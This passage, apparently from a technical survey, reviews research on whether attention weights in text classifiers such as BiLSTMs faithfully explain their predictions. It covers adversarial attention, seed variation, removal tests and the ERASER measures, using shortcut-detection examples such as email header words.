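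Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, repeated the shuffling test and measured the loss of accuracy. With the same scoring formula, shuffling lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on SST, 5.1 on IMDb and 0.9 on AG News. The largest loss among their classification datasets was 7.8 points, on Yelp reviews. On six datasets that pair two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, the losses ranged from 27.6 to 68.3 points. In those tasks the attention scores also depend on the second text, so the weights select what is relevant to a particular question, whereas a single-text classifier uses the same query for every input. The insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found is therefore typical of ordinary text classification, where people most often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts, but it does not extend to every use of attention.

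### Searching for different weights that give the same prediction

Random shuffles show what usually happens when the weights move. Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights as different as possible from the network's own that leave the prediction almost unchanged. This requires a way to measure the difference between two sets of weights, and they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD):

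JSD(a, b) = ½KL(a, m) + ½KL(b, m)

Here m is the average of the two sets of weights, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(a, m) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/mᵢ). Suppose a two-word text has original weights of (0.9, 0.1) and new weights of (0.1, 0.9). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). The first set's divergence from the average is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, which is 0.37. The second set's is the same by symmetry, so the JSD is 0.37. Identical weights have a JSD of 0. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, for a text of any length, and it is reached only when the two sets put all their weight on different words.

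The search treats each text separately:

1. Run the network normally and keep the hidden states, weights and output.
2. Adjust several new sets of weights in small steps to increase their JSD from the original weights. A smaller term in the formula also rewards them for differing from one another, so that the search does not find the same alternative repeatedly.
3. Apply a heavy penalty whenever a new set moves the output by more than a chosen limit, ε. For text classification ε was a TVD of 0.01, and for question answering it was 0.05.
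4. Discard any set that still breaks the limit, and record the largest JSD among the rest.

For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. Texts in which one word had a very large weight were slightly more resistant to such changes, but every dataset contained cases where a strongly highlighted word could lose its weight without affecting the prediction. In the one hockey or baseball message that Jain and Wallace print, the new weights changed the output by 0.001.

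In the film review, the adversarial weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the output stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that someone who saw only the new heatmap would hold "was" responsible, and that the two words cannot both be responsible. The τ between the original weights and the gradients for this review was also low, at 0.29.

The example shows that a different heatmap is compatible with the same prediction, but not that the network could have made that prediction without the word "waste". Moving attention away from "waste" leaves the word in the text, and the hidden state at "was" may contain information from it.

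The same problem would arise with an email header. If a classifier relied on "Posting" and attention highlighted it, the swapping test might still find other weights that gave the same prediction, because information about the header had spread to other positions. The original heatmap would then fail the test even though it highlighted the right word.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the network's own attention layer might never produce the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing, but a central objection they made to the swapping test was that it separates the weights from the layer that computes them. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that a prediction may have several good explanations. If a review contains both "waste" and "terrible", highlighting either word might be sufficient, even though the other would also work. They reply that a model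 should then highlight all of them, though they accept that others may be satisfied with one. People checking a classifier for shortcuts have reason to want them all. If the classifier relied on both "God" and "Posting", a heatmap that showed only "God" would be a sufficient explanation but would hide the reliance on "Posting".

The study also covered only a few common forms of attention, focused on recurrent networks, and left out translation and other tasks that generate text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the best-known studies on both sides of the dispute mostly tested classifiers.

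### Diabetes summaries, where attention behaved as hoped

The diabetes summaries were the main exception in the swapping test. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search could not find very different weights that preserved the prediction. When it predicted no diabetes, the search easily found such weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate diabetes with high precision, and that the predicted probability drops sharply if those words are missing or get too little attention. A summary without diabetes presumably has no equivalent words, so the distribution of attention matters much less.

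The correlation test gives a different impression of the same summaries. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.38 when the network predicted diabetes and 0.47 when it did not, so the correlation was lower in the cases where the weights mattered more. This supports the objection about irrelevant words. In a text of nearly 2,000 words, τ mostly reflects the order of words that have little to do with the prediction, and it can be low even when attention is concentrated on the few that do.

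A header word can be just as predictive of the label as a word in a medical record, as "Posting" was in the Christianity and atheism data. The diabetes result therefore gives some reason to hope that attention would expose a classifier's reliance on such a word. This evidence is indirect, because the predictive words in a discharge summary are probably ones that a doctor would also consider relevant, and none of the datasets contained a shortcut that Jain and Wallace knew the network was using.

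## Wiegreffe and Pinter's critique and their four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace later in 2019. They mainly criticized the swapping test, which keeps a trained network's hidden states and overwrites its attention weights. They found the correlation results convincing and did not dispute them. Jain and Wiegreffe, one author from each side, looked back on the dispute in a 2023 talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, and mentioned that the critics had at first been less accepting. In an early blog post, the critics also questioned whether rank correlation was an appropriate measure.

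For their experiments, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same BiLSTM design and six of Jain and Wallace's seven two-label datasets. They left out the drug tweets because some were no longer available.

### Two objections to the swapping test

The attention layer and the rest of the network train together, so each comes to depend on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that Jain and Wallace broke this connection by overwriting the attention weights directly, one text at a time. Jain and Wallace never produced a network that would compute the new weights itself. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, such weights do not explain what a network did as well as the weights it actually computed.

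They also think the search had too much freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 attention weights, and the new ones only have to sum to 1 and leave the network's single output score about where it was. Those two conditions leave 177 of the weights free to vary, as long as none becomes negative, so it is unsurprising that a search can find very different weights. Shuffling the weights had much more effect in one of Jain and Wallace's question-answering tasks, where the network chooses among many possible answers instead of two labels.

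Their other objection is that a second explanation does not make the first one false. They argue that attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". A review may contain several words that would each justify a negative label, but the attention layer still produces one particular set of weights.

Jain accepted much of this in a second blog post, which Jain and Wiegreffe summarise. Jain agreed that researchers should examine the whole attention model, but asked why they then show heatmaps for a handful of texts. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention identifies the one the model used.

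Jain's second question is the important one for shortcuts, because a developer needs to know which clue the classifier relied on. The objection about detached weights is a good reason not to treat the substitute heatmap as equal to the original, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Jain and Wallace still found that the trained network's final layer gave nearly the same answer wherever the weights fell.

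### Classifiers trained with uniform attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all. They retrained the BiLSTM with uniform attention, giving every position the same weight throughout training, so the rest of the network could adapt to it.

With equal attention weights, F1 on the hockey and baseball messages fell only from 0.942 to 0.934, which is about three extra errors in a test set of 334 messages. On AG News it fell from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network can do this well with equal weights, the attention layer may not have learned anything important, and it would not be surprising if changing its weights had little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and they therefore dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests. They kept SST as a borderline case.

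However, a network may use attention even if another network could do the task without it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, trained BiLSTMs with ordinary attention on the same datasets, then replaced the attention weights with equal ones without further training. The table compares the two experiments. The first two columns of scores come from Wiegreffe and Pinter, and the last column gives the loss Tutek and Šnajder measured, averaged over five runs.

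| Dataset | F1 with learned attention | F1 when trained with uniform attention | Loss of F1 when equal weights replace learned ones after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | F1 falls to 0 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.216 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.100 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.028 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.023 |
| Baseball, hockey | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.098 |

On the hockey and baseball messages, F1 falls by less than one point if the network is trained with equal attention weights, but by almost ten points if equal weights replace the learned ones after training. Networks that had learned to use attention therefore depended on it, including on a dataset that Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside because attention seemed unnecessary. Knowing that another network could do without attention is of limited use to someone checking whether a particular classifier relies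 on header words.

The amount of dependence also varies with the design. With a simpler scoring formula, the loss on these messages was 35.2 points. With the original formula and two BiLSTM layers instead of one, the loss was 0.9 points, and with three layers it was zero. Tutek and Šnajder describe the results for deeper networks as preliminary.

The hockey and baseball messages were also the only texts in the study that resembled emails. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these messages, so they could not run their other tests on the kind of data in which header shortcuts occur.

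### Eight random seeds

A network starts training from random numbers determined by a setting called the random seed. Two networks trained on the same texts with different seeds can be equally accurate but have different attention weights. Jain and Wallace had not measured how large these differences normally are, so readers could not tell whether the adversarial weights were unusually different.

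Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight networks with different random seeds. For each text, they measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD, at most about 0.69) between the new networks' attention weights and those of their original network, which they call the base model.

Changing the seed had surprisingly little effect on the attention weights for SST, but the weights varied widely for hospital summaries of patients without diabetes. Jain and Wallace had found it easy to construct very different weights for those summaries. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider that result less impressive because simply retraining the model with a new seed has a similar effect.

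High variation between seeds can also count against attention as an explanation, as Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge. If equally good networks make the same prediction but highlight different words, the highlighting may be partly arbitrary. Alternatively, the networks may rely on different words, in which case each heatmap could be faithful to its own network.

Comparing heatmaps cannot settle which of these is true. Suppose a developer retrains an email classifier and finds that "Posting" is no longer highlighted. The new classifier may have stopped using the header, or it may still use it without the heatmap showing it. The developer would have to remove the header and run the classifier again to find out.

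### A network trained to predict alike and attend differently

Wiegreffe and Pinter had complained that no network computed Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights, so they tried to train one that did. The second network has the same design as the base model. Training minimises the following quantity, added up over the texts:

L = TVD(p′, p) − λ KL(a′, a)

Here p and a are the base model's predicted probabilities and attention weights for a text, and p′ and a′ are the new network's. The first term is the total variation distance (TVD) between the two models' predictions, which penalises the new network for predictions that differ from the base model's. The second term uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to reward the new network for attention weights that differ. λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.

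Suppose the base model gives the words of a two-word text weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new network reverses them. KL(a′, a) is then 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1), or 1.76. With λ at 0.0008, the reward is 0.0014, so reversing the weights is worthwhile only if it shifts the predicted probabilities by less than 0.14 percentage points.

The new network has to use one set of learned parameters for every text, whereas Jain and Wallace could search for new attention weights for each text separately. For each dataset, Wiegreffe and Pinter report the most accurate network whose attention differed from the base model's by an average JSD of at least 0.4.

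| Dataset | λ | F1 of base model | F1 of new network | TVD between predictions | JSD between attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.0005 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.000525 | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.0008 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

On IMDb, the new network was as accurate as the base model (F1 0.906), and its predicted probabilities differed by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. But its attention weights were very different from the base model's, with a divergence of 0.405. This partly supports Jain and Wallace, because a trained network computed the alternative weights.

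Larger values of λ pushed the weights further apart. On IMDb, F1 fell only to 0.888 at an average JSD of 0.691, almost the maximum. On the diabetes summaries, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.645 at a JSD of 0.693. Attention was therefore much harder to manipulate without lowering F1 on the diabetes data, which is consistent with Jain and Wallace's findings on that dataset.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted how much the predictions changed as the attention weights moved further from the base model's. A curve that rises quickly means the weights are hard to manipulate, which supports using them as a faithful explanation, and one that rises slowly suggests the opposite. They concede that most of their curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's search had produced larger differences in attention for the same change in prediction, so Wiegreffe and Pinter call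 the earlier result a considerable exaggeration.

Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch". Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained network still gave several words a weight above 0.1. Both versions and the base model gave the review a probability of more than 0.998 of being positive.

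Tutek and Šnajder repeated this experiment and found it hard to interpret. The new network learns from the base model's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it also has to copy the base model's mistakes. Tutek and Šnajder suspect that this leads it to use the same patterns in the data, and so to have similar attention weights. If they are right, the experiment understates how different the weights could be.

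They also point out that a large JSD could mean either that the new network moved its attention from one relevant word to another, such as from "waste" to "terrible", or that it moved from a relevant word to an irrelevant one. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which words justify the prediction, and these datasets do not provide that information.

### Giving the weights to a network that reads one word at a time

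The remaining test asks whether attention weights are useful outside the network that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple network that processes each word separately, like Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. They gave it a fixed set of weights for every text, in both training and testing, and it used them to average its results for the individual words. They compared four sources of weights:

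- equal weights for every word
- weights that the simple network learned for itself
- weights from the BiLSTM base model
- weights from a network trained to attend differently, with λ at 0.001

The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
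| BiLSTM base model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's weights than with uniform weights or weights it learned itself. With the BiLSTM's weights, it even did slightly better than a BiLSTM trained with uniform weights, which reached 0.879 on IMDb. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights are not arbitrary and capture a kind of word importance that does not depend on the particular model.

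The adversarial weights were much worse guides than equal weights on SST and IMDb. On the diabetes summaries, they were better than equal weights but far worse than the base model's weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that adversarial weights are not true alternatives to ordinary ones.

The anaemia summaries are an exception, because the adversarial weights scored 0.932 and the base model's scored 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, which makes helpful weights hard to replace. They also note that the adversarial weights for this dataset were closer to the base model's, with an average JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere, but that gap is small for such a different result.

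On IMDb, using the adversarial weights as a guide gave an F1 of only 0.700, which suggests that they favoured words that reveal little by themselves. Yet the network that produced those weights had an F1 of 0.905. Its BiLSTM probably carried information from more useful words to the positions with high weights. The attention heatmap of an accurate network of this design can therefore leave out much of the evidence the network uses. The researchers trained this network to attend unusually, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

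### From useful weights to the words a model relied on

The guide test shows that the base model's attention weights carry information about which words predict the label. A faithful explanation has to identify the words that the BiLSTM relied on, and a word can predict the label well even if the BiLSTM based its decision on a different one. Wiegreffe and Pinter detected a kind of importance that does not depend on the model, but someone looking for a shortcut needs to know what a particular model relies on.

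The weights may also help the simple network because the BiLSTM processes the whole text before computing them, so they can reflect a conclusion it has already reached. In "the acting is good but the film is dull", a BiLSTM that accounts for the role of "but" might put most of the weight on "dull". The simple network would then correctly predict a negative review, although it cannot account for "but" without the BiLSTM's weights. Those weights would convey the BiLSTM's conclusion without showing how the BiLSTM reached it.

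Email headers make the problem concrete. Suppose a BiLSTM separates atheist from Christian messages mainly by whether "Posting" appears in the header, and consider two ways in which its attention weights might fall:

- Most of the weight falls on "Posting". The simple network learns that this word indicates atheism, and it classifies messages accurately.
- The BiLSTM carries information about the header to later positions, and most of the weight falls on "atheists" and "church". These words also predict the label, so the simple network is accurate again.

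Both sets of weights would pass the test, but only the first would reveal the header. Weights can therefore score well as a guide even if their heatmap hides the shortcut. The header would not cause a low score on ordinary test messages either, because it predicts the label there as well as it does in training.

### What the critics mean by an explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that part of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "explanation". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses it for a plausible, but not necessarily faithful, account of a decision. Mark Riedl, who also works on explainable AI, compares such accounts to the stories people tell to justify their past actions. In this sense, a prediction can have many explanations, so Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights fails. Researchers would have to ask people whether the explanations were convincing,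 which neither side did.

Jain and Wallace used a stricter definition, under which an explanation shows how responsible each word is for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that, under this definition, it is reasonable to require different weights to lead to different predictions. If a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not reveal how it gets from the text to the label.

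They also concede that adversarial weights exist for LSTM classifiers on some tasks, and that this should make anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" cautious. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, they argue only that attention gives a partial view of how the model works, because the weights are a real step in the computation, and that its value has to be tested for each model and dataset.

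The argument from definitions protects attention only as a source of plausible explanations, which are little help to someone looking for shortcuts.

Four years later, the two sides largely agreed. Jain and Wiegreffe list three conditions for treating attention as a faithful explanation: the model should need attention to perform well, the weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should help a model that reads words without context. They agree that attention in LSTM networks can be faithful under certain conditions, and that whether it is depends on the dataset and the model.

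Of the datasets in the 2019 study, the diabetes summaries come closest to meeting all three conditions. On these summaries, attention improved accuracy, large changes to the weights substantially reduced performance, and the weights helped the simple network a great deal. The weights were also useful for guiding the simple network on IMDb, but there a network could use almost entirely different weights and lose only 1.4 points of F1.

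Meeting the conditions would not prove that a heatmap is faithful, because a header could still be hidden in the way described above. Jain and Wiegreffe say faithfulness is difficult to evaluate because researchers have no known correct answer to compare with.

### Later versions of the tests

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, asked whether attention gives the most weight to the hidden states that are most informative about the network's output. They measured this with mutual information:

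I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over every pair of values x of X and y of Y. If X and Y are unrelated, the mutual information is 0. If Y has two equally likely values and can always be determined from X, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Their procedure had four steps:

1. Rank the hidden states in each text by attention weight.
2. Collect the top-ranked hidden states from all the texts into one group, the second-ranked into another, and so on.
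3. Sort each group's hidden states into clusters of similar vectors, and estimate the mutual information between the cluster and the output.
4. Use Kendall's τ to check whether the groups with more attention also have more mutual information. The version they used gives more importance to the highest ranks.

For a BiLSTM with the usual scoring formula, the average τ was 0.92. The agreement mostly came from learning. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights and trained the rest of the network around them, τ fell by 1.32 on the hockey and baseball messages. (It can fall by more than 1 because its lowest value is −1.)

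This is compatible with Jain and Wallace's correlations of 0.08 and 0.13 on the same messages because the two studies measured different things. Jain and Wallace compared the weights of individual words within a single text, while Wen and colleagues compared groups of hidden states drawn from many texts. Attention can identify informative hidden states very well even if it is a poor guide to which words made them informative.

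They also repeated the experiment of training a network to attend differently, and included the two datasets that Wiegreffe and Pinter had dropped. On the hockey and baseball messages, the new network had an accuracy of 0.90 and an average JSD of 0.391 from the original. On AG News, its accuracy was 0.96 and the JSD was 0.664, close to the maximum. Yet τ was only 0.09 lower than for the original network on the hockey and baseball messages, and 0.05 lower on AG News.

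Wen and colleagues consider this a sign that attention is robust. It also means that two networks can highlight almost entirely different words in the same articles and both score highly on the measure, so a developer cannot use it to decide which heatmap to believe. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis connects the output to the hidden states and not to the original words.

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) addressed the problem of alternative weights mathematically. Some differences between two sets of weights cancel out when the network adds up the weighted vectors, so they don't affect the result. Naim and Asher remove the part of the weights that cancels out and call the remainder efficient attention. Using Wiegreffe and Pinter's set-up, they report that original and adversarial weights with the same predictions have the same efficient attention,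 and that substituting a different efficient attention changes the prediction.

Efficient attention may therefore account more faithfully for what the attention layer contributes. It still does not reliably reveal whether a classifier relies on headers, because the weights apply to vectors that can mix information from several words. Naim and Asher also accept that very different weights may be harmless in text classification, where several passages may each be enough for the same prediction.

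### How recent studies cite the critique

Researchers still cite the 2019 exchange when deciding whether to use attention. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* cites the critique as support for attention "under certain conditions" and studies how people respond to heatmaps of medical documents. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) mentions uniform attention and different random seeds as possible criteria, and recommends caution in treating attention as an explanation. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) holds that raw attention weights are not enough to establish what causes a prediction, so researchers need to intervene on the model.

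Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) rely on the critique more directly in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*. Their classifier reads the description of a court case and predicts which laws are relevant. It computes separate attention weights over the sentences for each law, and they present up to three of the most heavily weighted sentences as the explanation. They describe Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper as a rebuttal of Jain and Wallace and repeat its argument that attention need not be the only explanation, but they do not discuss its concession about faithfulness.

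Pawar and colleagues also tested the explanations. They first deleted the highlighted sentences and checked whether the classifier still predicted the same law, then kept only those sentences and checked again.

| Dataset | Prediction disappears without the highlighted sentences | Prediction remains with only the highlighted sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Indian court cases, 100 sections of the penal code | 43.0% | 70.9% |
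| European Court of Human Rights, 10 articles | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The highlighted sentences were often sufficient to produce the prediction, but the classifier frequently didn't need them. In the human rights cases, it made the same prediction without them 87.8 per cent of the time. Pawar and colleagues suggest this is because the long case descriptions repeat the same facts. Their model encodes every sentence separately, so the mixing of information that occurs in a BiLSTM can't be the reason. They give no figures for randomly chosen sentences, so it is unclear how much of the 90.2 per cent depends on attention picking the right ones.

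The court data also contained a shortcut much like an email header. Some case descriptions named the sections of law the classifier was supposed to predict. Pawar and colleagues noticed this by reading a random sample of cases, not by examining attention weights. They masked every number in the descriptions so the classifier could not use the leaked section numbers. That was a sensible precaution, but it means their study cannot show whether attention would have exposed the leak.

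## Removing the words that receive most attention

If attention weights show which positions matter to a prediction, removing words in order of weight, highest first, should change the prediction after the fewest removals. Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing one word at a time. A removal test keeps each word out as it removes the next, and counts the removals until the prediction changes. If another ranking changes the prediction after fewer removals, attention did not rank the most important positions first.

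In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran such tests on Yahoo Answers questions, labeled with one of ten topics, and on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, labeled with a rating on a five- or ten-point scale. The average text length ranges from 73 words in the Amazon dataset to 395 in the IMDb dataset.

They trained six designs on each dataset, 24 classifiers in all. Three of the designs used hierarchical attention like that of Yang and colleagues, which weights the words in each sentence and then the sentences. The other three had a single attention layer over all the words. Each version came with three encoders:

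- a recurrent encoder similar to a BiLSTM
- a convolutional encoder that reaches at most two neighbours on either side
- no encoder, so that nothing mixes the positions before the final attention layer

### Zeroing a weight

To remove a position, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero, divided the remaining weights by their total so they summed to 1 again, and reran the final layer. In the earlier example, removing "dragged" from "the film dragged" leaves weights of 0.09 and 0.24, which become 0.27 and 0.73. Without this rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero, and the final layer would receive smaller inputs than it had in training.

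The test leaves the hidden states unchanged, which makes it easier for attention weights to pass. It measures whether the weights identify important hidden states, regardless of which words those states carry information about. In the hierarchical classifiers, the test removed whole sentences because it applied only to the last attention layer.

Serrano and Smith first compared the effect of removing the most heavily weighted position with that of removing a random one. Removing the top position changed the output probabilities more in the vast majority of texts. Where it did not, the two weights were usually almost equal. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top weight was 0.4 larger than the other.

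Few removals changed the predicted label. In the hierarchical classifiers with recurrent encoders, only 7.6 to 12.2 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, changed label when the sentence with the most attention was removed but not when a random sentence was. In 84.2 to 89.6 per cent, neither removal changed the label. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because texts are repetitive. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that would each be enough to identify the topic. They still found the result surprising, because these classifiers usually distribute attention over ten or fewer sentences.

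### How many positions must go before the label changes

Ideally, researchers would find the smallest set of positions whose removal changes the label and check whether attention ranks those positions first. That is impractical, because a text with only 20 positions has more than a million possible sets. Serrano and Smith instead removed positions one after another in four different orders:

- at random
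- by attention weight, largest first
- by gradient, meaning how quickly the probability of the predicted label rises as a position's weight increases
- by the product of the weight and the gradient

Removing words in order of attention often changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but in many cases it took far more removals than using the gradient or the product. In ten of the 16 classifiers with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. The product order often needed slightly fewer than the gradient order.

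Ranking positions by gradient worked better than ranking them by attention when several positions were removed together. When only one was removed, however, removing the position ranked first by attention changed the label more often than removing the one ranked first by the gradient in 14 of the 24 classifiers. The darkest word in an attention heatmap can therefore be a reasonable first guess at what influenced the label, even if the next few words are poor guesses.

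Changing the label took surprisingly many removals in every order. For some combinations of classifier and ranking, the median text kept its label until practically every position had been removed. The true figures are higher, because Serrano and Smith left out texts whose label never changed. A heatmap that highlights a handful of words is a poor summary of a decision that stays the same after hundreds of words are removed.

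In classifiers with a single attention layer, labels changed after far fewer removals with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and after fewer still with no encoder. In the Amazon classifier with no encoder, at most 12.4 per cent of reviews needed more than half their words removed before the label changed, whichever order Serrano and Smith used. With no encoder, attention also ranked positions about as well as the gradient, or better. But random removal changed labels sooner in these classifiers too, which suggests that their decisions were more fragile in general.

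Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across many hidden states. Zeroing the weight on "Posting" therefore has the same weakness as swapping the weights, because other hidden states still carry traces of the word. To test whether the classifier depends on the word itself, researchers have to delete it from the text and run the encoder again.

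### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Counting changed labels misses any removal that makes a classifier less confident without changing its answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language classifiers, proposed two measures based on probabilities. Let m(x) be the probability the classifier gives its predicted label for the text x, and let r be the highlighted words:

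comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being negative. If deleting the highlighted words reduces this to 0.3, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the highlighted words alone produce 0.8, sufficiency is 0.1. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Pawar and colleagues applied the same logic to court cases but recorded only whether the predicted law stayed the same.

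Attention gives every word a weight, so researchers must decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent in turn and averaged the results. The table shows their scores on film reviews for a classifier that passes BERT's output through a BiLSTM and an attention layer. Human agreement measures how well each ranking matches the passages that people marked as evidence, where 1 is a perfect match.

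| Ranking | Human agreement | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention agreed best with people but had the lowest comprehensiveness, so by this measure its highlighting was more plausible than faithful. On a dataset of factual claims to check against a text, it scored 0.037, barely better than the 0.034 for random words, while LIME scored 0.212. LIME has an advantage on this measure because it also works by deleting words.

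### Rescaling attention with a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tried to improve attention by changing the classifier. They gave each word in the vocabulary a score that does not depend on its context, and multiplied its hidden state by that score as well as by the attention weight:

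h = a₁s₁h₁ + a₂s₂h₂ + … + aₙsₙhₙ

In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each vocabulary word, multiplies the word's embedding by it and sums the entries to get the score s. Two other versions treat the entries of the embedding differently. Tying the score to the word alone was meant to offset the mixing of words in the hidden states. Classification performance stayed about the same.

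They tested five encoders, including BERT, on five of the datasets that Jain and Wallace used. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they deleted words from the text itself. The table gives averages for the simplest version, using the tanh scoring formula described earlier.

| Ranking | Label changes when the top word goes: original | Rescaled | Share of words removed before the label changes: original | Rescaled |
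|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.4% | 7.3% | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 8.2% | 10.2% | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Attention × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 0.32 | 0.17 |

When words were ranked by both attention and gradients, rescaling nearly halved the share that had to be removed to change the label. On the long anaemia summaries, the number of deletions fell from 220 to about 44. A heatmap of attention weights alone improved only slightly, and removing its top word became a little less likely to change the label. This makes sense because a position's contribution now depends on s as well as on the attention weight, and only the gradient takes s into account.

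For plain attention, the benefit depended on the encoder. The share fell from 0.56 to 0.48 with an LSTM and from 0.59 to 0.46 with BERT. It rose by 0.02 with both the convolutional encoder and one that processes each word separately, where there was less mixing to offset.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that in 40 of 50 comparisons, their best ranking beat three methods that do not use attention. They applied those methods to the original classifiers, without rescaling. Rescaling improved those methods too in most cases, so part of the advantage came from having a classifier that was easier to explain.

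### A message with two header words

Removal tests can go wrong when a text contains more evidence than the classifier needs. For example, a made-up classifier with no encoder separates atheist from Christian messages. In one message, "Posting" has an attention weight of 0.5, "Host" has 0.4, and the other words share the remaining 0.1. The final layer scores the hidden state of each header word at 4 and those of the other words at −1 on average, with positive scores favouring atheism. Deleting a word from the text has the same effect here as zeroing its weight, because each word's hidden state is independent of the other words and softmax rescales the remaining weights.

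| Words removed | Weighted score | Probability of atheism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| "Posting" | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| "Host" | 3.17 | 0.96 |
| Both | −1.0 | 0.27 |

A developer who deleted each word separately would conclude that the classifier ignores the header, although the header decides the label. Removing words cumulatively, starting with the one that receives the most attention, would reveal the dependence when the second word is removed.

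A heatmap that highlights only "Posting" scores poorly on one ERASER measure and well on the other. Its comprehensiveness is 0.02, meaning that removing the word barely lowers the predicted probability, which suggests that the word is unimportant. But its sufficiency is −0.01, meaning that the classifier is about as confident with that word alone as with the full text. Highlighting both words raises comprehensiveness to 0.70. Low comprehensiveness can therefore mean that a heatmap highlights the wrong words, or that it highlights only one of several words that could each support the prediction.

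Now suppose the rest of the message also favours atheism, with an average score of 1. Removing both header words lowers the probability of atheism from 0.98 to 0.73, so the label stays the same. A test that counts changed labels would miss the classifier's use of the header. A better test is to delete the whole header at once and compare the probabilities before and after.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, designed a test for data with repeated evidence. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it", where "liked" still reveals the sentiment after "great" has gone. The test has four steps:

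1. Rank the words in every text and mask the top 10 per cent.
2. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance.
3. Rank the words again using the new classifier, and mask another 10 per cent.
4. Repeat until no words are left, and compare the fall in performance with the fall when the masked words are random.

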